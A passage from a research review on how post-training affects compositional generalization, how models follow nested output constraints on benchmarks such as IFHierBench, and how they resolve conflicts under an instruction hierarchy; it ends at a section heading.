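In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) came to a much less favorable view of reinforcement learning. Their models see several pairs of colored input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output. The programs combine basic operations, called primitives, from a set of 119, such as flipping or recoloring a grid. An attempt counts as correct if the program also works on unseen pairs. Before training, the models solved none of the two-primitive tasks, even with 64 attempts.

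Some two-step programs do the same thing as a single primitive. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand call a program structurally irreducible if no shallower program does the same thing. Recoloring and then rotating a grid is irreducible, because no single primitive does both.

The examples shown to the model can still fail to show that the second step is needed. If every grid happens to look the same after rotation, recoloring alone explains all the pairs. Ma and Anand therefore also chose pairs that rule out every shallower program, and call such examples observationally irreducible. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B solved new two-primitive tasks within 64 attempts after fine-tuning on each kind of example.

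| Programs in the fine-tuning data | Pairs chosen to rule out shortcuts | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

More training data did not make up for examples that allowed shortcuts. Training on randomly chosen two-step programs, or on nearly twice as many single-step ones, gave a score of at most 2.2%, compared with 33.6% for training on 250 irreducible examples. The solved tasks covered 139 of 427 different pairs of primitives, so the model had not just memorized a few combinations.

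Reinforcement learning added little to fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned only on single primitives still scored 0% on two-primitive tasks after reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning had included irreducible two-step programs, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 2.1 percentage points, but the gain disappeared at 256 or more attempts. Scores at depths 3 and 4 did not improve.

Adding three-step programs to the fine-tuning data helped at depth 3 but hardly at all at depth 4. The table gives Ma and Anand's pass@64 scores with different numbers of these programs:

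| Depth of the test tasks | No three-step programs | 250 programs | 500 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

Each depth has 500 test tasks, so 2.4% is 12 tasks. Ma and Anand put the noise in a related experiment at about 1%, so the depth-4 scores show a slight improvement at best. The extra examples also helped with shallower programs, probably because a three-step program contains two-step parts. Ma and Anand conclude that a model needs examples at each depth it is supposed to handle.

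### Compositions within reach

Ma and Anand's 0% result has a simple explanation if the model never wrote a correct two-step program. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, state the general condition. Suppose the model takes some useful step in a fraction p of its attempts, and attempts with that step succeed more often than attempts without it, by a margin Δ. The push that reinforcement learning gives toward the step is then proportional to

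p(1 − p)Δ

If the model never takes the step (p = 0), reinforcement learning does not push it toward that step. The push is about 250 times as strong when the model takes the step half the time as when it takes it once in a thousand attempts. Earlier training can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether training on shallow compositions helps a model learn deeper ones, using arithmetic in which unfamiliar symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems with two to five arithmetic steps. They also trained some versions of the model on two-part problems, in which the answer to the first part becomes a number in the second. Then they trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Models that had seen two-part problems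 improved substantially. The others did not improve at all, even though they had learned to solve the individual parts.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. But Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to compositions of two functions, which their model could already solve sometimes, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started it at three or more parts. Their model without two-part examples may therefore have had almost no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning on two-part problems might have worked there too, but they did not report testing this.

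In another of their experiments, the model first learned to solve short problems by working backward from the result. Further reinforcement learning on problems of the same length lowered its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps from 24.5% to 18.4%, while reinforcement learning on the longer problems raised it to 50.8%. These results fit Yuan and colleagues' better than they may seem to, because Yuan and colleagues also used harder problems for reinforcement learning than for the fine-tuning before it.

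The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning needs a model to succeed at least occasionally comes from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used string functions from Yuan and colleagues' study. A small transformer that had learned chains of one and two functions never produced a correct answer during reinforcement learning on chains of five, even with twice as many tokens for its attempts. The researchers then had the model apply the functions one at a time, joined the results into solutions for whole chains, and briefly fine-tuned the model on these. Although only 77% of the solutions were correct, the model then improved steadily with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning overcame the lack of reward, but the experiment did not test generalization to untrained depths, because the model had now trained on chains of five.

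In another of their experiments, the gains did extend beyond the training length. They trained a model to turn descriptions such as "output the first five lines, then sort them" into chains of commands for the Bash command line. They used the model's own predictions for single commands to build training examples with two to four commands. Accuracy also rose on longer chains of five and six commands, without reinforcement learning. This task is easier in one respect, because the model has to write the commands in order but not work out what each one produces. Accuracy still fell from an average of 88% when every command had appeared in training chains to 73% when one had appeared only alone, and to 46% when all had appeared only alone.

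### Skills and routing

A model that can perform each operation can still fail if it sends the wrong result to the next one. Kong and colleagues call the operations "skills" and the rules that decide which earlier results each operation receives "routing". In f(g(x)), the result of g goes straight to f. In f(g(x), h(x)), the model has to keep the result of g while it works out h, and then give both results to f.

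Kong and colleagues combined 24 of the string functions with ten kinds of routing. They fine-tuned a model on solutions to depth-3 compositions, then used reinforcement learning on either single operations or more depth-3 compositions. On unfamiliar depth-4 compositions, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8% with single operations and 42.6% with compositions. Training on compositions also improved accuracy on single functions, although the model had never been trained on them individually.

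They then removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data. Restoring the functions as single exercises barely improved accuracy on deeper compositions that used them, but restoring them inside compositions recovered much of the lost accuracy. Withholding a kind of routing had a similar effect, and there shallow compositions helped more.

Accuracy on new compositions was highest when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shared no compositions, and lowest when fine-tuning had covered all the compositions used in reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning still had to include every function. When it left out four of them, accuracy on unfamiliar depth-3 compositions after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%.

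*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in programming-style tasks. One task starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and asks the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the result is [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences. Training on sequences transferred well to single operations, but transfer in the other direction was poor.

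The gap between the model trained on single operations and the one trained on whole tasks widened when they had to alternate between insertions and deletions. It was widest when they had to merge results from separate branches, as in a balanced formula. Both models handled single operations almost perfectly in that task, but the one trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero as the merged tasks grew. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, though it also declined sharply. Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions generated by a program worked well on problems of familiar size but poorly on larger ones, where reinforcement learning did better.

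He and colleagues explain the imbalance with an upper limit on the failure rate:

failure rate on the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single operations

C measures how poorly training on single operations covers the situations that arise within a longer task. With the best possible coverage, C equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate on single operations fails at most 20% of 20-step tasks. If the steps often involve situations that were rare in training, C is much larger, and the limit on the failure rate may guarantee nothing. Merging creates situations that never occur in single operations, so even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't guarantee success on tasks that involve merging.

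In a small test with requests that require calls to software tools, He and colleagues again found that training on single calls transferred poorly to requests with several. The calls are parallel, so no call depends on another's result, and the test is evidence more about handling several requirements at once than about nesting.

### The same operators in different shapes

Most of these experiments use chains, in which each new operation increases both depth and length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates depth from length using Countdown. An expression with four numbers always has three operators, but they can be nested differently. In (A + B) ÷ (C − D), the addition and subtraction are both directly inside the division, so the depth is two. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the second division is inside the subtraction, which is inside the first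 division, so the depth is three.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning alone, on puzzles with three and four numbers. They made the arrangements about equally common in the training data because the usual way of generating puzzles strongly favors simple sums. The table shows how often answers were correct when the last operation was division.

| Arrangement | Depth | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
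|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 2 | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers on the left | 3 | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers on the right | 3 | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The models learned the balanced arrangement first and used it most reliably, even though all three arrangements have the same number of operators. This is good evidence that structure matters apart from length. Depth isn't the only structural factor, because which side had more numbers also made a difference, especially for the smallest model. Park and colleagues suggest that a model writing A ÷ ( … ) has to commit to the division before writing the complicated part. Models that learned from example solutions acquired the arrangements in a different order, so the difficulty doesn't come entirely from the puzzle.

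The percentages count only answers in which the model chose a given arrangement, so they don't measure how often it solved the puzzles that required that arrangement. A model could look reliable with deep expressions by using them only when the solution was easy to find.

The models also solved larger puzzles than any in training. With 32 attempts, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. To test systematicity, Park and colleagues removed A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from training. The model still learned to produce these patterns. Before training, it could already write such expressions but almost never used them for the right puzzle.

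### Why the studies disagree

Yuan and colleagues tell the model which functions to apply, whereas Ma and Anand's model has to discover them. Adding a third function to a chain therefore requires only one more step of execution, but adding a third primitive to a program may require searching through far more possibilities. With 119 primitives, and ignoring restrictions on which fit together, there are about 14,000 two-step programs and about 1.7 million three-step ones. Ma and Anand also contrast their findings with earlier results on simpler nested functions.

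This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Countdown also requires search, and models trained with reinforcement learning still solved larger puzzles. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the problem states the composition in full, and reinforcement learning failed without earlier examples. Those two results fit better with differences in what the models had learned beforehand. Qwen2.5 could already write the required Countdown expressions, though rarely in the right place, whereas Ma and Anand's models could not write the programs at first.

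Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled this earlier learning directly by pretraining a transformer on chains of simple symbol-replacement rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It developed strategies for these problems only when pretraining had organized the rules into procedures for reducing a problem, not when the model knew only the separate rules.

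Earlier training doesn't fully explain Ma and Anand's results. After fine-tuning on irreducible examples, their model could solve some two-step tasks, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on. But reinforcement learning brought no improvement at depth 3, where Yuan and colleagues saw a large one. The difference between finding a program and executing one more plausibly explains this discrepancy.

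The choice of metric does not fully explain the difference between Ma and Anand's results and those of Yuan and colleagues. Pass@64 can hide an improvement in reliability, because a problem the model solves once in 20 attempts is already almost certain to count as solved, and raising that rate to one in two barely changes the score. Ma and Anand's low scores for reinforcement learning may therefore understate its practical value at depth 2. But Yuan and colleagues' gains at depth 5 increased with the number of attempts, and they should have shrunk if the metric were the whole explanation.

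Shortcuts in the training data clearly affect what models learn from fine-tuning. In Ma and Anand's experiment, the score fell from 18.3% to 0.1% when both protections against shortcuts were missing. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid steps that resembled shortcuts, and that its early gains leveled off. The string functions allow shortcuts too. Removing repeats from "abc" changes nothing, so a model could skip that step without penalty. However, the starting model in Yuan and colleagues' study ignored the composition in most of its answers and was almost always wrong at depth 3, so skipping steps can't account for much of the later success. Shortcuts also can't explain why reinforcement learning failed to increase the depth the model could handle in Ma and Anand's experiment, because nearly all the shortcuts had been removed.

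### Raising the depth in stages

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried shallow compositions on more realistic material by linking ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one determines a number in the next. For example, if the first answer is 7, the second problem might use the number "6 less than" that answer. They trained Qwen3 models on linked pairs and tested them on chains of three.

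| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are at pass@1, so they reflect better reliability. Models trained only on single problems already solved many of the chains, unlike the models that had to learn artificial functions from scratch. Pretraining on ordinary mathematics had presumably taught the single-problem models to use one result in the next calculation.

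The link between the problems was essential. Training on pairs of unlinked problems gave worse results on standard tests than training on single problems, and telling the model the first answer removed the benefit of linking them. Only 0.43% of the answers examined had a correct final answer despite a wrong first result, so the models rarely bypassed the intermediate step.

Training only on chains of three was no better than training only on pairs, but increasing the depth in stages worked better. For the 4B model, the average score on six standard tests rose from 28.1% after training on single problems to 34.4% after adding pairs and 36.4% after adding chains of three. Some of this gain may come from the additional training. A gradual increase also suits reinforcement learning, because each stage makes success at the next depth more likely, which gives the model something to learn from.

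## How current models follow nested output constraints

Developers of commercial models keep their training data private, so outsiders can only infer whether a test is more deeply nested than the training examples. Outsiders can still measure whether rules become harder for models to follow inside nested parts of an answer.

### Flat tests

Most tests of instruction following have no nested constraints. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, adds one to three constraints, such as "write more than 400 words", to an ordinary request, and a short program checks each one. It has 25 types of constraint, all of which apply to the whole response. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that even some models with two billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval.

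Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models have overfitted to the 25 types of constraint in IFEval. To test this, they wrote IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, although no prompt has more than two constraints, so unfamiliar constraints can cause failures even without nesting. Pyatkin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model on constraints that are not in IFBench, which raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts have fewer.

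### Conditions inside conditions

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench to test how models follow combined constraints. An "And" instruction sets several constraints at once, a "Chain" instruction sets several tasks to complete in order, and a "Selection" instruction makes the required output depend on a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Nested instructions put one of these combinations inside another. For example, if a customer's comment is negative, the model might have to work out the reason and then do one of two things, depending on whether the complaint is about the product.

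The score is the share of yes-or-no questions about the response that get a "yes". A program answers questions about things like length, and GPT-4 answers the rest. The table shows the scores of a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the best model overall.

| Combination | Nesting depth | Number of instructions | Questions per instruction | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1 | 475 | 4.1 | 88.1% |
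| Chain | 1 | 70 | 4.8 | 78.7% |
| Chain | 2 | 170 | 6.2 | 75.9% |
| Selection | 1 | 80 | 2.9 | 81.5% |
| Selection | 2 | 224 | 4.4 | 77.2% |
| Selection | 3 or more | 46 | 5.8 | 69.4% |
| Selection and Chain | 2 | 30 | 4.4 | 80.2% |
| Selection and Chain | 3 or more | 55 | 6.2 | 62.6% |

Scores fall with depth in every group, but the scoring method accounts for some of this. If a model picks the wrong branch of a condition, it fails every question about the correct branch. It therefore gets credit for a constraint behind two conditions only if it chooses correctly at both. A model that is right 90% of the time at each condition is right at both 81% of the time, even if the inner choice is no harder than the outer one. The deepest Selection instructions are also about twice as long as the others.

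A model can also pick the right branch by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore grouped instructions that differ only in the facts, such as one about the Mona Lisa and one about a painting of a horse. A model passes a group only if it meets every requirement for every version. GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups with nested conditions, which is close to what its ordinary score implies. At 77.2% per question and 4.4 questions per instruction, it would pass about 10% of groups with two versions if its errors were independent.

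### Rules inside sections and fields

IFHierBench, which Mao and Chen published in July 2026, nests the parts of the output instead of the conditions. It has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth from 0 to 3. Depth is the number of containers around the innermost text that has its own constraint. A container can be a JSON object, a list, a Markdown document or a set of labeled sections. Of the 35 constraint types, 10 apply to containers and 25 to the text inside them. The 25 text constraints come from IFEval and ComplexBench, so the benchmark is new mainly in where it applies constraints.

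The news brief with a headline and bullets shows how a prompt takes shape. It starts as an IFEval task, "Write a news brief of no more than 80 words". GPT-5.4 removes the word limit, suggests keywords and lists suitable formats. A program then builds a tree of constraints from the outside in:

| Part of the response | Containers around it | What the checker requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 | A JSON object with the keys "headline" and "bullets" |
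| Headline | 1 | The words "report" and "policy", and at most 60 characters |
| Bullets | 1 | A list of three items |
| Each bullet | 2 | At most 15 words |

The program makes sure the constraints are compatible. Two six-letter keywords and a space take up 13 characters, so a headline of 13 to 60 characters can satisfy both rules. Templates then turn the tree into sentences.

The checker follows the same tree. It parses the response as JSON, looks for the two keys, and tests the headline, then the list and each bullet. It can therefore detect that "policy" appears in a bullet but not in the headline, which a check of the whole response would miss. It also avoids the leniency of some model judges. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o judged 66% of responses to prompts with ten instructions to be fully correct, while a program accepted only 21%.

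One mistake can count against several constraints, because when a container is missing, everything inside it fails. According to Mao and Chen, a container also fails if any of its parts fails.

### Accuracy by depth

Mao and Chen tested seven models. GPT-5.5 did best, but the share of its responses that met every constraint fell from 86.7% at nesting depth 0 to 49.3% at depth 1, 43.3% at depth 2 and 35.3% at depth 3. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 78.7% to 22.7% over the same depths, and none of the other models exceeded 6% at depth 3. Mao and Chen attribute the sharp drop to models learning mostly from flat instructions.

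Deeper prompts also have more constraints. Mao and Chen do not list the number at each depth, but the proportions can be estimated from their scores, because overall instruction-level accuracy pools all constraints and so gives more weight to depths with more of them. The overall figures for all seven models fit closely if depths 0 to 3 contain about 7%, 20%, 30% and 43% of the constraints. Each depth has 150 prompts, so the average prompt at depth 1 has about 2.9 times as many constraints as the average prompt at depth 0. The ratio rises to about 4.3 at depth 2 and 6.1 at depth 3.

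These ratios let us apply the independence baseline. If GPT-5.5 meets all the constraints in 86.7% of flat prompts, it should meet all of 2.9 times as many constraints in about 66% of responses (0.867²·⁹). The figures in brackets below are predictions calculated this way, assuming that nesting has no effect.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% (66%) | 43.3% (54%) | 35.3% (42%) |
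| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% (50%) | 28.0% (36%) | 22.7% (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% (43%) | 14.0% (29%) | 6.0% (17%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% (27%) | 2.0% (14%) | 4.0% (6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% (15%) | 2.0% (6%) | 2.7% (2%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% (15%) | 2.0% (6%) | 1.3% (2%) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% (12%) | 2.0% (5%) | 1.3% (1%) |

The number of constraints alone would produce most of the performance drop between depths 0 and 3. The four weakest models would nearly always fail a flat prompt with that many constraints, so their collapse is poor evidence about the effect of nesting.

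Every model did worse than predicted at depth 1, which suggests that the first container causes some extra loss. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, further nesting did not clearly add to that loss. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% of its predicted score at depth 1, 80% at depth 2 and 84% at depth 3. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which fell further below the prediction at each level.

The baseline is rough because, with 150 prompts per depth, each score is uncertain by several percentage points, and the calculation magnifies the uncertainty in the depth-0 score. The calculation also assumes that constraints are equally hard at every depth. If the deeper prompts have a larger share of easy constraints, such as including a certain key, the comparison could hide a real effect of depth. It could also suggest an effect of depth where there is none, because Vasileva found that each added constraint lowers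 the success rate on the others even without nesting. A direct test would give models the same constraints in flat and nested form.

### Losses at the first container

GPT-5.5's instruction-level accuracy also drops with the first container, from 95.2% at depth 0 to 59.8% at depth 1, then stays at 59.7% at depth 2 and rises to 66.9% at depth 3. Nearly half of the responses at depth 1 were perfect, whereas almost none would have been if the failures had been spread evenly across responses. Assuming equal numbers of constraints per prompt, the imperfect responses met about 21% of their constraints at depth 1 and about 49% at depth 3.

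Most of these constraints seem to have failed because their containers did. When Mao and Chen ranked the 35 types by difficulty, the models' combined pass rate was above 81% for 30 of them. Yet the models satisfied only about 40% of constraints overall. Both figures can be right only if the ranking leaves out constraints that failed along with their containers. The types that were difficult on their own mostly involved counting. The models met a required length in characters 53.5% of the time and a required number of words 67.3% of the time.

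Gemini 3 Flash lost even more this way. At depth 3, its imperfect responses met only about 2% of their constraints. The model's overall instruction-level accuracy (24.1%) is lower than its prompt-level accuracy (33.2%) because the deepest prompts contribute far more constraints than the flat ones. Mao and Chen took this gap as another sign of the same problem, but at each separate depth, Gemini's instruction-level accuracy is the higher of the two.

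A container can fail because the model left out a section, or because it wrote the right content in a form the checker rejects, such as a JSON object with an introductory sentence before it. After a trial run for *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) made their checker more tolerant of cosmetic differences, including a code block around JSON, and 8% of its verdicts changed. Mao and Chen checked samples of GPT-5.4's work on the prompts by hand, but they report no similar check of how the program reads the responses. The cause of failure matters less to a developer whose own software reads the output, since that software may also reject the introductory sentence.

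Some of the nested prompts are also strange. One requires a rap about an abyss as a Markdown document with an "Imagery" section in capitals. Another requires a college recommendation as a JSON object, with a Markdown heading inside one of its values. Models have probably seen few examples of either. Part of the loss at depth 1 could therefore come from unfamiliar combinations of task and format, in which case more natural prompts would reduce it.

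### Explicit reasoning

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with reasoning effort set to high, and Mao and Chen credit the models' results at depth 3 to planning. For the 150 deepest prompts, they recorded the order in which the model's reasoning first mentioned each constraint. They compared this with a depth-first order, which finishes one branch of the tree before starting the next, and a breadth-first order, which finishes one level at a time. Depth-first was the closer match for 67% of Claude's responses and 62% of GPT-5.5's.

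This analysis describes the order of the reasoning but doesn't show that reasoning caused the success. To show that, Mao and Chen would have needed to run the same model with less reasoning or none. The order is also weak evidence of planning, because their sample prompts already list most constraints branch by branch, so a model that worked through such a prompt from top to bottom would look depth-first. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering, yet it met all the constraints in only 2.7% of its responses at depth 3.

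Better evidence on whether reasoning helps comes from flat prompts, where the constraints are not nested. *When Instructions Multiply* gave OpenAI's o3-mini ten instructions at once, at three levels of reasoning effort. The model followed all ten in 53% of responses at low effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. In coding tasks with six style rules, the figures were 18%, 15% and 37%. Vasileva, however, found that having models plan before writing did not change how many constraints they could handle. Correcting a finished answer, or making up to five attempts, allowed only one or two more constraints. Reasoning probably helps with nested constraints too, but no one has measured by how much.

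### More instructions without more nesting

*When Instructions Multiply* also keeps the writing task the same while increasing the number of compatible instructions from one to ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on individual instructions fell only from 95% to 93%, but the rate at which it followed all of them fell from 95% to 48%. That is the rate expected if failures on different instructions are independent (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

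On IFHierBench, by contrast, the much newer GPT-5.5 met only 59.8% of individual constraints at depth 1. Its flat scores suggest about three constraints per prompt at depth 0 (0.952³ is 86%), and so eight or nine at depth 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's per-instruction accuracy barely fell on a flat list of about that length. The two tests use different constraints, but the comparison supports the idea that containers lower accuracy beyond the effect of adding more constraints.

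The number of instructions a model can follow depends heavily on what the instructions require. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, models had to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, and the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* repeated the test in May 2026 with longer lists, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, concludes that long files of instructions are now practical.

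The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because including one required word in a report rarely makes it harder to include another. Even at 99%, a report with 5,000 required words lacks about 50 of them. On Vasileva's more varied constraints, the rate at which GPT-5.5 met every constraint fell below 50% when there were seven. Each added constraint reduced compliance with structural constraints, such as the number of paragraphs, twice as much as compliance with constraints on words. Arize used the same version of GPT-5.5 as Mao and Chen, so a difference in model version cannot explain why it handled thousands of keywords but struggled with a few nested rules.

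*Instruction Capacity* tries to remove these differences by making every instruction equally simple. Each instruction is a rule that replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy. When every word needed replacing, it could apply only about 18, so the number of replacements mattered as well as the number of rules.

Instructions can also conflict. Anand and Chattaraj gave three models up to 20 instructions chosen at random. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since 15 of the 231 pairs of instructions contradict each other. In one case, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to output JSON, which made it impossible to follow four of the other seven instructions, including one for a Markdown heading. The models also failed about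 12% of the remaining, compatible pairs more often than the separate success rates of the two instructions would predict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also found that conflict helps explain why performance falls as the number of instructions grows.

Nesting can resolve some of these conflicts. A response can't be both a bare JSON object and a Markdown document, but one value in the object can contain a Markdown heading. For this to work, the prompt has to state where each rule applies, and the model has to apply it only there.

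### Longer procedures

A long procedure is closer to a nested calculation, because later steps use earlier results. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models two numbers and a list of simple arithmetic steps, such as adding the two numbers and then subtracting the second number from the result. On average, the models gave the right final answer for 63% of five-step procedures and 20% of 95-step procedures.

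This drop is smaller than it would be if errors at each step were independent. In that case, a model that got 63% of five-step procedures right would complete almost no 95-step procedures. A few strong models can supply most of the successes, as in Vasileva's pooled results. Some failures also came from missing answers or skipped steps rather than arithmetic errors. The share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, and models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure had. The networks that Lake and Baroni tested on SCAN also stopped too early on long commands.

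Panda and colleagues also kept the number of steps fixed but let steps use results from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the most recent ones. This lowered average accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Greater nesting can't explain the drop, because the longest chain of dependent steps tends to become shorter when steps can skip over recent results. The models had more trouble finding the right earlier result, a skill also needed when a policy refers back to a definition or an exception several clauses earlier.

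## Following many levels of instruction priority

Applying each rule to a different part of the output resolves some conflicts between instructions. In the remaining conflicts, the model has to follow one instruction over another. An instruction hierarchy determines which one takes priority by ranking the sources of instructions.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed this ranking for language models in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because these models gave text from a stranger as much authority as the developer's instructions. Real operating systems give programs different privileges, and they argued that a model should likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. In their order, the system message from the model's provider outranks the user's messages, which outrank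 text returned by tools such as a search engine. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system and the user.

### Keeping and dropping instructions

A model that respects the ranks has to find the conflicts, compare the ranks of the instructions involved, drop the losers and keep everything else. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact rule for this. Start with the set of all possible responses, called B₀, and go through the instructions from the highest rank down. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy instruction i, then

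Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore uses each instruction to narrow the set of acceptable responses, ignoring any instruction that would leave none. Guo and colleagues apply this rule to all of a source's instructions at once, which, taken literally, would discard a user's whole message because of one forbidden request. Applying the rule to each instruction separately makes more sense.

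The table does this for part of a coding prompt from ManyIH-Bench, a test by Jingyu Zhang and colleagues in which rank 1 is the highest. The three license rules exclude one another. (A file could contain two license notices, but the test treats the licenses as alternatives.)

| Rank | Instruction | Fits the rules kept so far? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Include the MIT License notice | yes | keep |
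| 2 | Include the Apache 2.0 License notice | no, conflicts with rank 1 | drop |
| 3 | Variable names have at least three characters | yes | keep |
| 5 | Variable names have at least five characters | yes | keep |
| 8 | Variable names have a single letter | no, conflicts with ranks 3 and 5 | drop |
| 10 | Include no license notice | no, conflicts with rank 1 | drop |

A model can't just keep one rule per topic. For example, the rank 3 and rank 5 rules on names both apply, because names of five or more letters satisfy both.

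A dropped instruction must also stop counting against lower-ranked ones. Suppose the highest-ranked instruction asks for a single sentence, the next for a comparison table, and the lowest for plain text without formatting. The table conflicts with both of the others. Because the first instruction rules it out, the third still applies, and the sentence must not be in bold. A model that dropped every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one would wrongly drop the third as well. With more ranks, whether the last instruction applies can depend on a decision about each one above it. The model then has to make these decisions in order, as in a nested calculation, although no instruction is contained in another.

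### Two to four levels

The first broad measurements of this skill appeared in 2025. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 3,538 examples of nine tasks and ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, earlier conversation and tool outputs. In one task, the system message contains an instruction to extract the verbs from a text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. Each task also has a version with no conflict and a reference version with all the compatible instructions in one user message.

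GPT-4o averaged 91.9% on the reference version and 70.0% when instructions conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the reference version, at 92.3%, but only 14.0% under conflict. The best open-weight model under conflict, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8%. Scores on the reference version were thus a poor predictor of whether a model would follow the right instruction in a conflict. Although the benchmark ranks four kinds of input, its examples typically involve a conflict between two sources. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a later study of instruction conflicts, notes that most such benchmarks put each conflict between two levels.

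*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) tested simpler conflicts. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposite constraints, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five, and gave each constraint the higher rank in turn. When given one constraint at a time, the six models satisfied 74.8–90.8% of the constraints. When one constraint was in the system message and its opposite in the user message, the models obeyed the system message in only 9.6–45.8% of cases on average. The models also had preferences that overrode the ranks. For example, all six favored lowercase over capitals and longer texts over texts of fewer than five sentences.

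Geng and colleagues then told the models explicitly which constraint should take priority, and in some prompts also labeled the two constraints "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2". The table shows how often the models followed only the higher-priority constraint.

| Model | Rank shown only by the system message | Priority stated | Priority stated and constraints labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
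| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 46.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 19.1% | 53.7% |

The labels made a large difference, although they added no new requirement. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from not recognizing which instruction had priority, rather than from being unable to follow it.

Stating the hierarchy in the prompt may help recent models more than it helped earlier ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that it helps little. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) added a short note asking models to think about how the system and user messages relate and to follow the system message if they conflict. On the conflicts in IHEval, the note raised Qwen3-8B's score from 34.8% to 46.5%, and that of the newer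 and larger Qwen3.6-35B from 71.1% to 91.0%.

### Up to twelve levels

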